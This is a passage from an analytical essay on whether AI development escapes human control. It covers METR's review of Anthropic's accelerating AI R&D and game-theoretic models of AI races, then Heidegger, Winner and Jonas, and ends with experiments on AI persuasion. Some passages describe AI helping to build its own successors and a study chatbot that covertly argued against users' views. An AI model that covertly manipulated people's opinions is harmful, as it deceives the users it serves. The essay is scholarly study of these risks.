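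METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved on this index before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the old rate on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3.

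METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not. By that estimate, if the rate doubled, it would have risen to about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR called this attribution substantially uncertain.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect, estimating that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's speed is different from the company's. For example, if an improvement takes five weeks of human work and five weeks of waiting for a training run, doing the human work 12 times as fast would cut the total from ten weeks to about 5.4, and the company would progress only 1.85 times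 as fast.

The index could also exaggerate progress, because it covers tasks that are easy to check and the earlier rate may have been unusually slow. Readers cannot judge how serious these problems are. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public version lacks key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the evidence was commercially sensitive and could show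 other companies how to go faster.

Anthropic's earlier public account had also been less informative than its private one. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in August the company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed low catastrophic risks, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

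### Whether this is self-augmentation

AI fits Ellul's theory in one respect better than anything he could have seen in 1954. A shortage of people to try new combinations can limit the pace of invention, and AI can try some of them. If METR is right, most of the recent acceleration came from using one generation of models to develop the next.

It is less clear that the growth now feeds on itself. A doubling could be a single step up to a faster but steady pace, in which case five years would bring ten years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the pace instead kept doubling every year, from 2 to 32 times the old rate, the same five years would bring 62 years' worth. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and had no confidence in this conclusion. Some forecasters had underestimated the effect.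 Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor without human help.

AI does not yet develop new AI without people. METR found that AI could not, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that it soon might. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remain in control and use the models largely as assistants. People also pay for the computing power.

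Ellul thought people's role in this was incidental, because existing techniques and the demand for efficiency would lead almost anyone in their position to make the same decisions. If so, replacing the managers or investors would hardly change the pace. One company's record over one year is not enough to test this, and even Anthropic's later decision to delay a training run is weak evidence about the whole ensemble unless other developers slow down too.

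The redactions are a small piece of evidence against Ellul. The accumulation he described depends on engineers passing improvements on to other engineers. Anthropic chose to interrupt that exchange, partly to protect its business and partly, it said, to avoid speeding up other developers. But the secrecy makes it harder for governments and the public to know how fast the technology is advancing.

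## How competition defeats what each competitor wants

Ellul expected almost anyone in a manager's or investor's position to make the same decisions, because modern societies teach people to value efficiency. Competition is a simpler explanation, and it applies even to people who don't care about efficiency. A company or government may understand a technology and want to slow it down, but still press on because a rival would gain if it stopped. Wiener reasoned similarly when he decided that suppressing cybernetics would only hand it to worse people.

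### Rivalry as a filter on free choices

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a theory he called military-economic adaptationism. Groups of people may freely choose which technologies to use, but every way of life needs resources to survive and spread, and groups compete for resources through trade and war. If one group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, the others must eventually adopt it too or fall behind, even if nobody wants the overall result. Farming, for example, probably made the typical person less healthy, but farming peoples spread over most of the world.

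Dafoe wanted to explain why scholars disagree about technological determinism. Historians who follow the design of a single machine see people arguing, changing their minds and making choices. Those who study whole centuries see steady trends, such as ever faster transport. Dafoe thought both could be right about the scale they study. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he compared the first group to scientists who study how wind makes ripples and would be wrong to dismiss someone who noticed that the sea rises and falls with the Moon. He answered the old argument that technology merely opens a door by saying that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

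Dafoe's clearest case is Japan. During their roughly 250 years of rule, the Tokugawa shoguns brought the country's gunsmiths under central control and paid them not to make guns. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Japan's gunsmiths made matchlocks throughout the Tokugawa period, so Dafoe exaggerates when he says that the country had forgotten how to make firearms. But its weapons had fallen far behind, and its rulers could no longer choose to restrict guns once a stronger navy appeared.

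The theory holds only under certain conditions. The technology must give its users a real advantage, and rivals must be able to reach those who decline it. Japan held out so long partly because it was an island. The pressure often takes decades or centuries to work, so it leaves many local and short-lived choices open. The rivalry also has to last. Dafoe thinks military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, and states have ended some rivalries by treaty, but he notes that the fear of losing ground to an adversary still influences governments.

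His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, so fear of invasion hardly shapes its housing policy. Dafoe granted that military pressure is weaker than it was, but gave a counterexample from the historian Thomas Hughes. Britain long kept local power stations, which suited its decentralised politics, and adopted a national grid only when they became too expensive, a change that Dafoe links to the pressure of war. He had argued earlier in the interview that competition works largely through anticipation. Aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for a crash, and governments similarly copy a rival before it defeats them. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test. Dafoe accepts that a government that copies a rival out of admiration looks much like one that copies it out of fear. It is also easy to label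 whatever survived "fitter" after the fact. The theory explains most where people can identify the advantage beforehand, as the Japanese could when they saw ships moving upwind without sails.

### A race to build the first AI

Dafoe's theory predicts that rivals will adopt a useful technology, but not how carefully they will build it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how much safety competing teams would give up to be first. They assumed that the first powerful AI would transform the world, so that finishing second would be worth much less. The model has four parts:

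- Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. If it wins, s is the probability that its AI works, and 1 − s is the probability of a disaster.
- The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

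Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The follower decides whether to undercut the leader as follows:

1. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only with a safety level below s − D.
2. By winning, the follower gets at most just under s − D, the probability that its own AI works.
3. By losing, it gets s × (1 − e), the probability that the leader's AI works times what that is worth to the follower.
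4. It therefore undercuts the leader if s − D > s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader keeps its lead by choosing a safety level of D/e, capped at 1. The chance of disaster is 1 minus that level.

With D = 0.2 and e = 1, a leader that chose a safety level of 0.5 would lose to a follower that chose just under 0.3. The follower would lose nothing by taking that risk, because it considers the leader's victory worthless. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its safety level to 0.2, where the follower could win only by taking no precautions and causing certain disaster. The leader then wins, but with an 80 percent chance of disaster. Halving enmity to 0.5 lets the leader raise its safety level to 0.4, which lowers the chance of disaster to 60 percent. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

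In the case with e = 0.5, both teams would do better if the follower could credibly promise not to undercut. The leader would then be fully safe and get 1 instead of 0.4, and the follower would get 0.5 instead of 0.2. Both teams know this, but neither can bring it about alone.

### When knowing more raises the danger

Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

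| What each team knows | e = 1, µ = 2 | e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 78% |
| Both teams' | 42% | 67% |

In the first column, a team that knows nothing expects an even chance of winning. Cutting its safety from 1 to 0.9 raises that chance by about 5 percentage points but adds a 10 percent risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The team gains nothing from the cut, so it keeps its safety at 1.

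Teams that know each other's capabilities can tell when cutting safety would help them win. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8, close to the maximum of 2. If each team knows only its own capability, each expects to win easily, and the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.95. If they know both, the stronger team sees that its rival is only 0.1 behind and cuts its safety level to 0.1. This raises the chance of disaster from 5 percent to 90 percent.

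In this model, the outcome is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, but it is not always most dangerous when they know both capabilities. In the second column, capability matters little, so a weak team that knows only its own capability takes risks. With low enmity, it would take less risk if it also knew how far ahead its rival was.

All this assumes that teams choose once, simultaneously, and cannot respond to their rival. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down and that only the winner's precautions matter. Later models with different assumptions get different results.

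### The number of rivals and the cost of safety

In the 2013 model, extra teams usually add danger. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds instead that two rivals are the worst case and that adding more makes everyone more careful. In his model, every developer ends up with a product, and looser restrictions make that product stronger. A catastrophe hits everyone if the loosest restrictions chosen by any developer pass an unknown threshold. A developer that is more careful than the most reckless one therefore competes with a weaker product without making anyone safer, so all of them end up equally reckless.

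Suppose that a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as winning is good, and that a product 1 percent stronger than its single rival wins 57 percent of the time. If risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen, Polborn's formula gives a 42 percent chance of catastrophe with two developers and 21 percent with ten. The risk is lower with ten because a slightly stronger product is less likely to beat all its rivals, while a catastrophe is just as bad for whoever causes it. If a 1 percent advantage wins only 51 percent of the time, the risk with two developers falls to 7 percent. These figures describe the safest stable outcome, but complete recklessness is also stable because no developer benefits from being the only careful one.

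*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of companies, because its model adds up the dangers from all of them. If the total stays fixed as companies join, each company's research contributes a smaller share, so a company that slows down alone reduces the danger less. Which result applies to AI depends on whether the danger comes mainly from the most reckless developer or from all developers together. Nobody knows yet, and the answer may differ between a leak of one dangerous AI model and an economy full of unreliable ones.

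Gan also calculates how much a common limit on research could achieve, using assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, three racing companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. A common limit would stretch the 18 months to 69 and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without limiting speed, would cut it only to about 54 percent. These results depend on the borrowed assumptions and are not an estimate of the actual risk.

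*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), an unfinished draft, adds wealth to the 2013 model. If AI makes everyone richer, including the loser, people become less willing to risk their lives for still more consumption, so faster growth makes the race less intense. But a poor follower may race harder because it has less to lose. In one example with a small lead, humanity has a 25 percent chance of surviving the race, while a benevolent planner would choose a 67 percent chance. Many people would reject a planner who accepts a one-in-three risk of extinction to make survivors 55 times richer, so the gap between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone.

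In Currie's second model, safety costs money but does not slow development, so the leader can deter the follower by spending more on safety, not just on capability. A follower that expects to live with the leader's AI has less reason to race if that AI is likely to be safe. In the 2013 model, extra precautions by the leader would have encouraged the follower to try to overtake it. The result therefore depends heavily on whether precautions slow developers down, and by how much.

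### Two games with different remedies

People who call AI development a race often mean a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. But a race can also start when each side would prefer to pause if the other did.

Suppose two states compete for a prize worth 10. If both pause until development is safe, each has an even chance of winning the prize, and that chance is worth 5. If one races alone, it wins the prize unless there is a disaster, which has a 20 percent chance. If both race, the risk is the same and each has an even chance of winning. Both states lose the same amount in a disaster, which is 10 each in the first table. The first number in each cell is A's expected payoff and the second is B's.

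| Disaster costs 10 | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 5, 5 | −2, 6 |
| A races | 6, −2 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A gets 6 instead of 5 by racing if B pauses, and 2 instead of −2 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2. In the second table, a disaster lowers each state's payoff by 30.

| Disaster costs 30 | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 5, 5 | −6, 2 |
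| A races | 2, −6 | −2, −2 |

Now A prefers to pause if B pauses, because racing would bring 2 instead of 5. It still prefers to race if B races. It is stable for both to pause or for both to race, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. With these numbers, A should pause if it thinks B is more than 57 percent likely to pause. If a disaster meant a loss of 100, a 20 percent chance that B pauses would be enough.

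*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a more pessimistic argument. It treats a catastrophe as a loss that both sides share and that therefore cancels out, so the fear of coming second decides whether they race. The tables support this argument only when the rival is already racing. If B races, A gains 4 by racing too, in both tables, however bad the catastrophe would be. But if B pauses, A would create the whole risk by racing, so the loss no longer cancels out.

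Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, call the situation in the second table "Trust". Trust is one of four possible situations in their own model, which assumes a 15 percent risk from racing. In "Preemption", which includes the prisoner's dilemma, both states race. In "Safe Harmony", each pauses whatever the other does. In "Subversion", a cautious leader pauses while a laggard races to catch up. Preemption is most likely when the two states are nearly level and the winner takes everything.

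Competitors in a prisoner's dilemma won't keep a promise to pause unless someone can punish whoever breaks it, but in a game of trust, each side needs only good evidence that the other is pausing.

### Restraint between rivals who can respond

Real companies can change their decisions over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety improves at a fixed, slower rate. A disaster can happen only while the most capable AI is ahead of safety, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms can either race or "pace", which means advancing together no faster than safety does.

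They find that racing is the only stable pattern when the danger is low, pacing is the only one when it is high, and either can last when it is in between. For example, suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety improves at half the firms' top speed. Profits then grow faster by 0.5 when both firms race than when both pace, so the firms race if the rate of disaster is below 0.5. If its rival races regardless, a firm that slows down loses 1 in profit growth, so it keeps racing unless the rate of disaster is above 1. Between 0.5 and 1, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down, much as in the second table.

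Information makes restraint easier here, whereas it had the opposite effect in the 2013 model. Teams in that model could use information only to decide how much risk to take. Here, firms can also use it to respond when a rival speeds up, and the prospect of a response discourages cheating. If firms can hide their progress until they release a model, a cheating firm can build a lasting lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, and that firms may benefit from letting an outside evaluator such as METR report on their internal progress. On this account, Anthropic made mutual restraint harder when it kept the most informative evidence out of METR's public assessment. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, considers firms that cannot properly observe whether a rival has stopped. Each would stop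 if the other did, but both carry on in a war of attrition.

### What AI companies and states say they want

Leaders of AI companies now talk as though they were in a game of trust. Fudenberg and Koh report that after Amodei called in September 2026 for slower development of AI capabilities, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI voiced their support. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the frontier. According to Gan, people in the industry object that a company that slows down may lose its commercial lead to a rival.

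These statements fit the first table as well as the second. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side also prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, so it would sincerely call for everyone to slow down and would still cheat if everyone did. Critics of pacing suspect established companies of wanting government intervention to protect them from new competitors. Only a company's behaviour after its rivals had verifiably slowed could settle the question, and no company has yet been in that position.

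The evidence from companies' behavior so far is mixed. In 2024 several safety researchers left leading laboratories, including members of OpenAI's Superalignment team, saying that commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety, as the 2013 model would predict. Six companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race. Anthropic, however, delayed a training run without waiting for its rivals, which a player in a strict prisoner's dilemma would not do. But a short delay is a small sacrifice, so it reveals little about what the company would do if the sacrifice were large.

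An experiment gives some support to the idea that people race mainly because others do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Unsafe choices depended on the opponent's behaviour, habits formed in the early rounds and the fear of falling behind, and appetite for risk alone could not explain them. The participants had far less at stake than a company or a state, but company leaders are probably no less afraid of falling behind.

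There is less evidence about states, and it is less encouraging. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that a unilateral pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to build superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed intolerable.

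Polborn describes an earlier case in which fear of a rival competed with fear of a shared disaster. In 1942 Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, learned that a nuclear explosion might set off the oceans or the atmosphere. At first he thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to run that risk. He later set a limit of about three in a million, and the project continued when calculations put the risk slightly below it. Polborn calls such precision pure fantasy, because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. Compton would have stopped if the risk had exceeded his limit, but he judged it while believing that Germany might get the bomb first.

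Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful about states because they think people increasingly recognise how bad a loss of control would be. They cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But voters' fears change the game only if governments act on them. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the prisoner's dilemma model for a different reason. They argue that its supporters overestimate the benefits of winning and overlook that a state that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. If so, officials who believe the first table describes their situation may create the race they fear, even if both states' real interests match the second.

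The companies' rivalry is easier to end than the states'. A law binding every American developer would remove their fear of one another, though not of Chinese competitors. No government can bind both the United States and China, so each would have to be able to check that the other had slowed down.

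## How technology shapes the aims of the people who direct it

Some philosophers have described a failure of control in which the people who direct a technology come to want whatever it can supply. Rivalry can stop a company from doing what it knows it wants, but this failure is less visible because nobody feels thwarted or has an obvious reason to object. Martin Heidegger gave the most general account of how people's aims change in this way. Langdon Winner and Hans Jonas gave accounts that people can check against particular organisations and products. Researchers have also measured how far AI models can change people's opinions, which is a related but separate question.

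### Why Heidegger distrusted the will to master technology

When a technology seems to be slipping out of control, people usually try harder to master it. Heidegger, in *The Question Concerning Technology*, published in 1954, argued that this response belongs to the condition it hopes to cure. His argument has five steps:

1. Technology is a means to human ends. This is correct, and it is as true of a jet aircraft as of a weather vane.
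2. It is also incomplete, because making something involves a way of seeing. A silversmith who makes a chalice brings together silver, a shape and a religious rite, so that a sacred vessel appears where there was only metal. Heidegger calls this "revealing".
3. Modern technology reveals things as resources, which people can extract, store and use on demand.
4. Nobody chose this way of seeing. People find themselves already taking part in it, and they come to see one another as resources too.
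5. To master technology is to treat it as one more thing to put in order. The will to master it therefore comes from the same way of seeing.

Heidegger compares old and new machines. A windmill turns when the wind blows but stores no energy, whereas a coal mine supplies coal that is stockpiled to heat a boiler later. A power station on the Rhine turns the river into a supplier of water pressure. He calls anything seen as a supply kept ready for use "standing-reserve", and he calls this way of seeing Enframing (*Gestell*).

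For the fourth step he points to the phrase "human resources" and to a forester who walks the same paths as his grandfather. Whether he knows it or not, the forester is now part of a chain. He works for a timber industry that needs cellulose for paper, and the paper goes to newspapers and magazines, which shape public opinion.

Heidegger thought that people came to see nature as a set of forces to be calculated before they built machines that suited this outlook, so the machines were not its source. Mathematical physics arose almost two centuries before power machinery, and he thought physicists already saw nature this way. Ruin (2022), in *The Limits of Artificial Intelligence*, finds a similar pattern in nuclear power, cybernetics and AI, which all express an old wish to control our surroundings and have all made people afraid of becoming powerless.

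The weakest part of the argument is its history. Millers stored water behind dams for centuries before anyone built a hydroelectric plant, so the wish to keep energy in reserve is not uniquely modern. Heidegger also makes his claim hard to test. To the objection that the Rhine is still a river in a landscape, he replies that it is one only as an attraction for tour groups. If he can redescribe every other way of valuing a river as another way of using it, no evidence could count against him.

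The fourth step does not show that people are stuck with this outlook. Nobody chose it, but people can change things nobody chose, as they do with the English language. The fifth step shows less than it seems to, because a remedy can share the character of the problem and still work, as when a surgeon uses a knife to treat a knife wound. But Heidegger has a reasonable point that better control would not by itself lead anyone to ask what the control is for.

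### Releasement

In a 1955 speech in Messkirch, his home town, Heidegger called his alternative *Gelassenheit*, usually translated as "releasement". He thought it would be foolish to attack technical devices, since everyone depends on them. People can use them and still be ready to put them down, so that the devices do not take over their lives.

In the same speech, Heidegger distinguished two kinds of thinking. Calculative thinking is working out how to reach a given result, such as getting more electricity from the Rhine. Meditative thinking is asking what the electricity is for and what else a river might be. He feared that people would come to regard calculation as the only kind of thinking, though he did not object to calculation itself.

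Releasement does not offer a way to regain control, and trying to force oneself to stop wanting control is self-defeating, like trying hard to fall asleep. Heidegger accepted this, and wrote in the 1954 essay that "human activity can never directly counter this danger". He recommended reflection, attention to "little things" and the arts, which he thought might awaken another way of seeing. An individual can follow this advice, but it does not help a government decide whether to license a reactor.

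Thomson's *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (2025) applies these ideas to current worries about AI. He begins with Heidegger's 1951 remark to students that what is most thought-provoking is that we are still not thinking. Thomson points out that the German word for "thought-provoking", *bedenklich*, ordinarily means worrying or alarming. Many people are now alarmed about AI and think they must act at once to stop or control it. Thomson believes that their alarm also gives them something important to think about, but that they can recognise it only by stepping back, at least briefly, from the demand to act.

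A company that speeds up to beat its rivals and a regulator who wants to slow it down both treat AI as a process to be managed, and neither has to say what AI is for. Industry witnesses at the US Senate hearings likewise treated only the timing and manner of its release as open questions. Stepping back would let people ask whether they want AI and what they want it for. A brief pause for thought carries little risk, but a long one is dangerous if the harm grows in the meantime, as it does whenever a regulator is slow.

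### Goals chosen to suit the instrument

Winner's version concerns organisations. In *Autonomous Technology* he used the term "reverse adaptation" for the adjustment of human ends to fit the available means. He thought that large technical organisations often begin with their tools and then find goals to suit them, rather than the other way round. Such an organisation may control the market it sells to, influence the politicians who regulate it, or promote the needs it serves. It may also announce a crisis that only it can solve, or look for a new mission to match its equipment.

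One of his cases is NASA, the American space agency. In 1961 President Kennedy set it the goal of landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade, which it did in July 1969. It then had rockets, launch sites and thousands of skilled engineers, but no goal of comparable importance. Its planners proposed a space station, a reusable shuttle to supply it, and a mission to Mars. In 1972 President Nixon approved only the shuttle, although there was no station for it to supply.

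Events after Winner's book appeared fit his description even better. NASA had defended the shuttle as cheap transport, which it could be only if it flew very often. The agency therefore needed cargo, and the government decided to move nearly all its satellites onto the shuttle. Officials had begun to choose what to launch, and how, to suit the vehicle. The shuttle never made more than nine flights in a year, and after the *Challenger* accident in 1986 the government moved many satellites back to ordinary rockets.

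This is good evidence that an organisation's official goals can follow from the equipment it has, but weaker evidence that anyone came to want different things. Before 1969, engineers already wanted to keep their jobs and politicians already wanted votes from districts with aerospace factories. Outsiders could also still refuse funding, and NASA's share of federal spending fell from over 4 percent in the mid-1960s to about 1 percent a decade later.

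Changing a goal can also be a sign of good control, as when a parcel company drops a delivery promise because snow has closed the road. To tell a sensible change from one driven by the equipment, it helps to ask whether the new goal would appeal to someone who did not already own the equipment. A country without a shuttle might well want satellites in orbit, but it would have no reason to insist on launching them with a crew.

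The same question will apply to AI companies if demand falls short of the computing power they have committed to buy. They would then have a strong reason to discover needs that could be met with a lot of computing. Some of these would be real needs that nobody could afford to meet before, so discovering them when there was computing power to spare would not alone show that a company had invented them.

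### Goals that nobody had before

Jonas thought that this happens to whole societies, including people who don't work for technical organisations. In a 1979 essay, *Toward a Philosophy of Technology*, he argued that the relation between means and ends no longer runs in only one direction. People develop new techniques to reach old ends, but new techniques also suggest ends that nobody had thought of, by making them possible. Nobody had wished for a symphony orchestra in the living room, open-heart surgery or coffee in a disposable plastic cup. Once such things exist, people come to regard them as necessities, and engineers then have to improve them.

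An obvious reply is that these ends are old ones in a new form. Heart patients want to live, as sick people always have, and people enjoyed music long before the gramophone. Some specific wishes, such as the wish to fly, are also older than the means of fulfilling them. The Greeks told the story of Icarus more than two thousand years before anyone built an aeroplane.

The reply is right about very general ends, but people do not organise their lives around those. A hospital plans for a certain number of heart operations, not for the desire to live, and a family saves for a particular machine. Jonas seems correct about these specific aims. He explains how people come to want a technology, whereas entrenchment explains why they keep it after they have stopped wanting it.

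A goal is not suspect merely because it arose from a technology. Nobody wanted heart surgery in 1850, before it existed, but few patients today would give it up for that reason. The loss of control is clearer when an option becomes a requirement. Someone who is glad to have the option of a mobile phone may be less glad when their bank requires one.

### How far AI can change people's opinions

Heidegger, Winner and Jonas described influences that nobody intended. AI models can also influence people deliberately, by arguing with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a partner, and rated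 it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether the partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political.

| Persuader | Average shift towards the assigned view, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
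| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models (first two experiments) | 13.9 points |

The debaters included four world champions, who chose the topics with their colleagues and prepared in advance. The AI models' advantage seems to have come from how much information they supplied. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than coached debaters. These limits cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could barely tell which partners were making things up.

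In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg's team resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The shift caused by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift caused by human persuaders was no longer detectable. The team also detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

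People in these experiments had agreed to discuss an assigned topic for pay. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a situation closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

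Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an open debate.

The covert chatbot could argue only when its topic came up, so people who seldom discussed economic policy would have seen few of its arguments. A 1-point shift across all voters could still decide a close election. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI is persuading people on a large scale outside experiments, although every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. A successful covert campaign might go undetected, so this lack of evidence is less informative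 than the experiment's result.

### What a changed opinion says about a person's aims

A person's opinion of a policy depends on what they want and on what they believe the policy will do, so new information can change their opinion without changing what they want. For example, someone who has always wanted fewer traffic deaths might oppose a lower speed limit until they learn that it would prevent many of them.

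Much AI persuasion seems to work this way. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports experiments in which people discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI model. When the model could offer relevant facts and counterarguments but had no instruction to persuade, belief in the theory fell by 11.6 points. When researchers told participants that the model would try to persuade them, belief fell by 9.1 points, not detectably different from the drop in the standard version. The effect was much weaker only when the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument.

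Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which avoids that scrutiny by deceiving them. An open argument based on facts lets people judge for themselves. However, few people could inspect 37 claims in 14 minutes, and participants in the policy experiments were poor at spotting false ones. Some of what the researchers measured may therefore be closer to manipulation, even if it didn't change people's aims.

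A changed opinion is also an unreliable guide to what people will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both attitudes and behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues summarise this earlier work as showing that an AI model's effects on the two can be unrelated, and that conversations packed with information are less effective at producing political action. Someone with a new aim would probably act on it, so a changed opinion may not reflect a new aim.

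These experiments could also miss the kind of change Heidegger and Jonas had in mind. All three groups in the eight-week study used a chatbot. If using one had taught everyone to want instant answers, or to value only questions a chatbot answers well, the groups would have changed alike and the comparison would have shown no effect. To detect such a change, researchers would need a group without chatbots and would have to ask, probably over several years, what people were trying to achieve in their work or friendships. They would also need to begin before nearly everyone had changed.

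The results therefore give less reason to fear that ordinary chatbot use is changing people's political views without their noticing, but they provide little evidence about whether AI is changing what people want.

### Whether people could notice that their aims had changed

If technology shaped the will completely, nobody could know it, because people would judge their aims by standards that the same technology had supplied. Heidegger could not then have written his essay. If the shaping is only partial, people can notice and resist it, and the will is freer than he suggests.

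Heidegger chose the second option. He wrote that the modern way of seeing is "never a fate that compels", and that people never become mere resources because they take part in the ordering. He thought people were approaching a point where they could see things no other way, but had not reached it. This avoids the contradiction but leaves the claim vague, since he gives no way to tell how close that point is.

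Even when technology only partly shapes people's aims, the effect can be serious, because people often notice it only with outside help. The fox in Aesop's fable decides that the grapes it cannot reach are sour, and a bystander can see why better than the fox can. Written records can provide a similar outside view. For example, anyone can compare NASA's stated purpose in 1961 with its stated purpose in 1972. Comparisons with societies that use the same technology for different purposes can also help.

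Parents, schools and friends also shape what people want, so an aim can be a person's own even if it was influenced by something else. A more useful test is whether people would keep the aim after learning how they came to have it. Heart surgery easily passes this test, but an official who discovered that the shuttle's main purpose was to keep the shuttle flying might well reconsider that aim.

### No test for better and worse technologies

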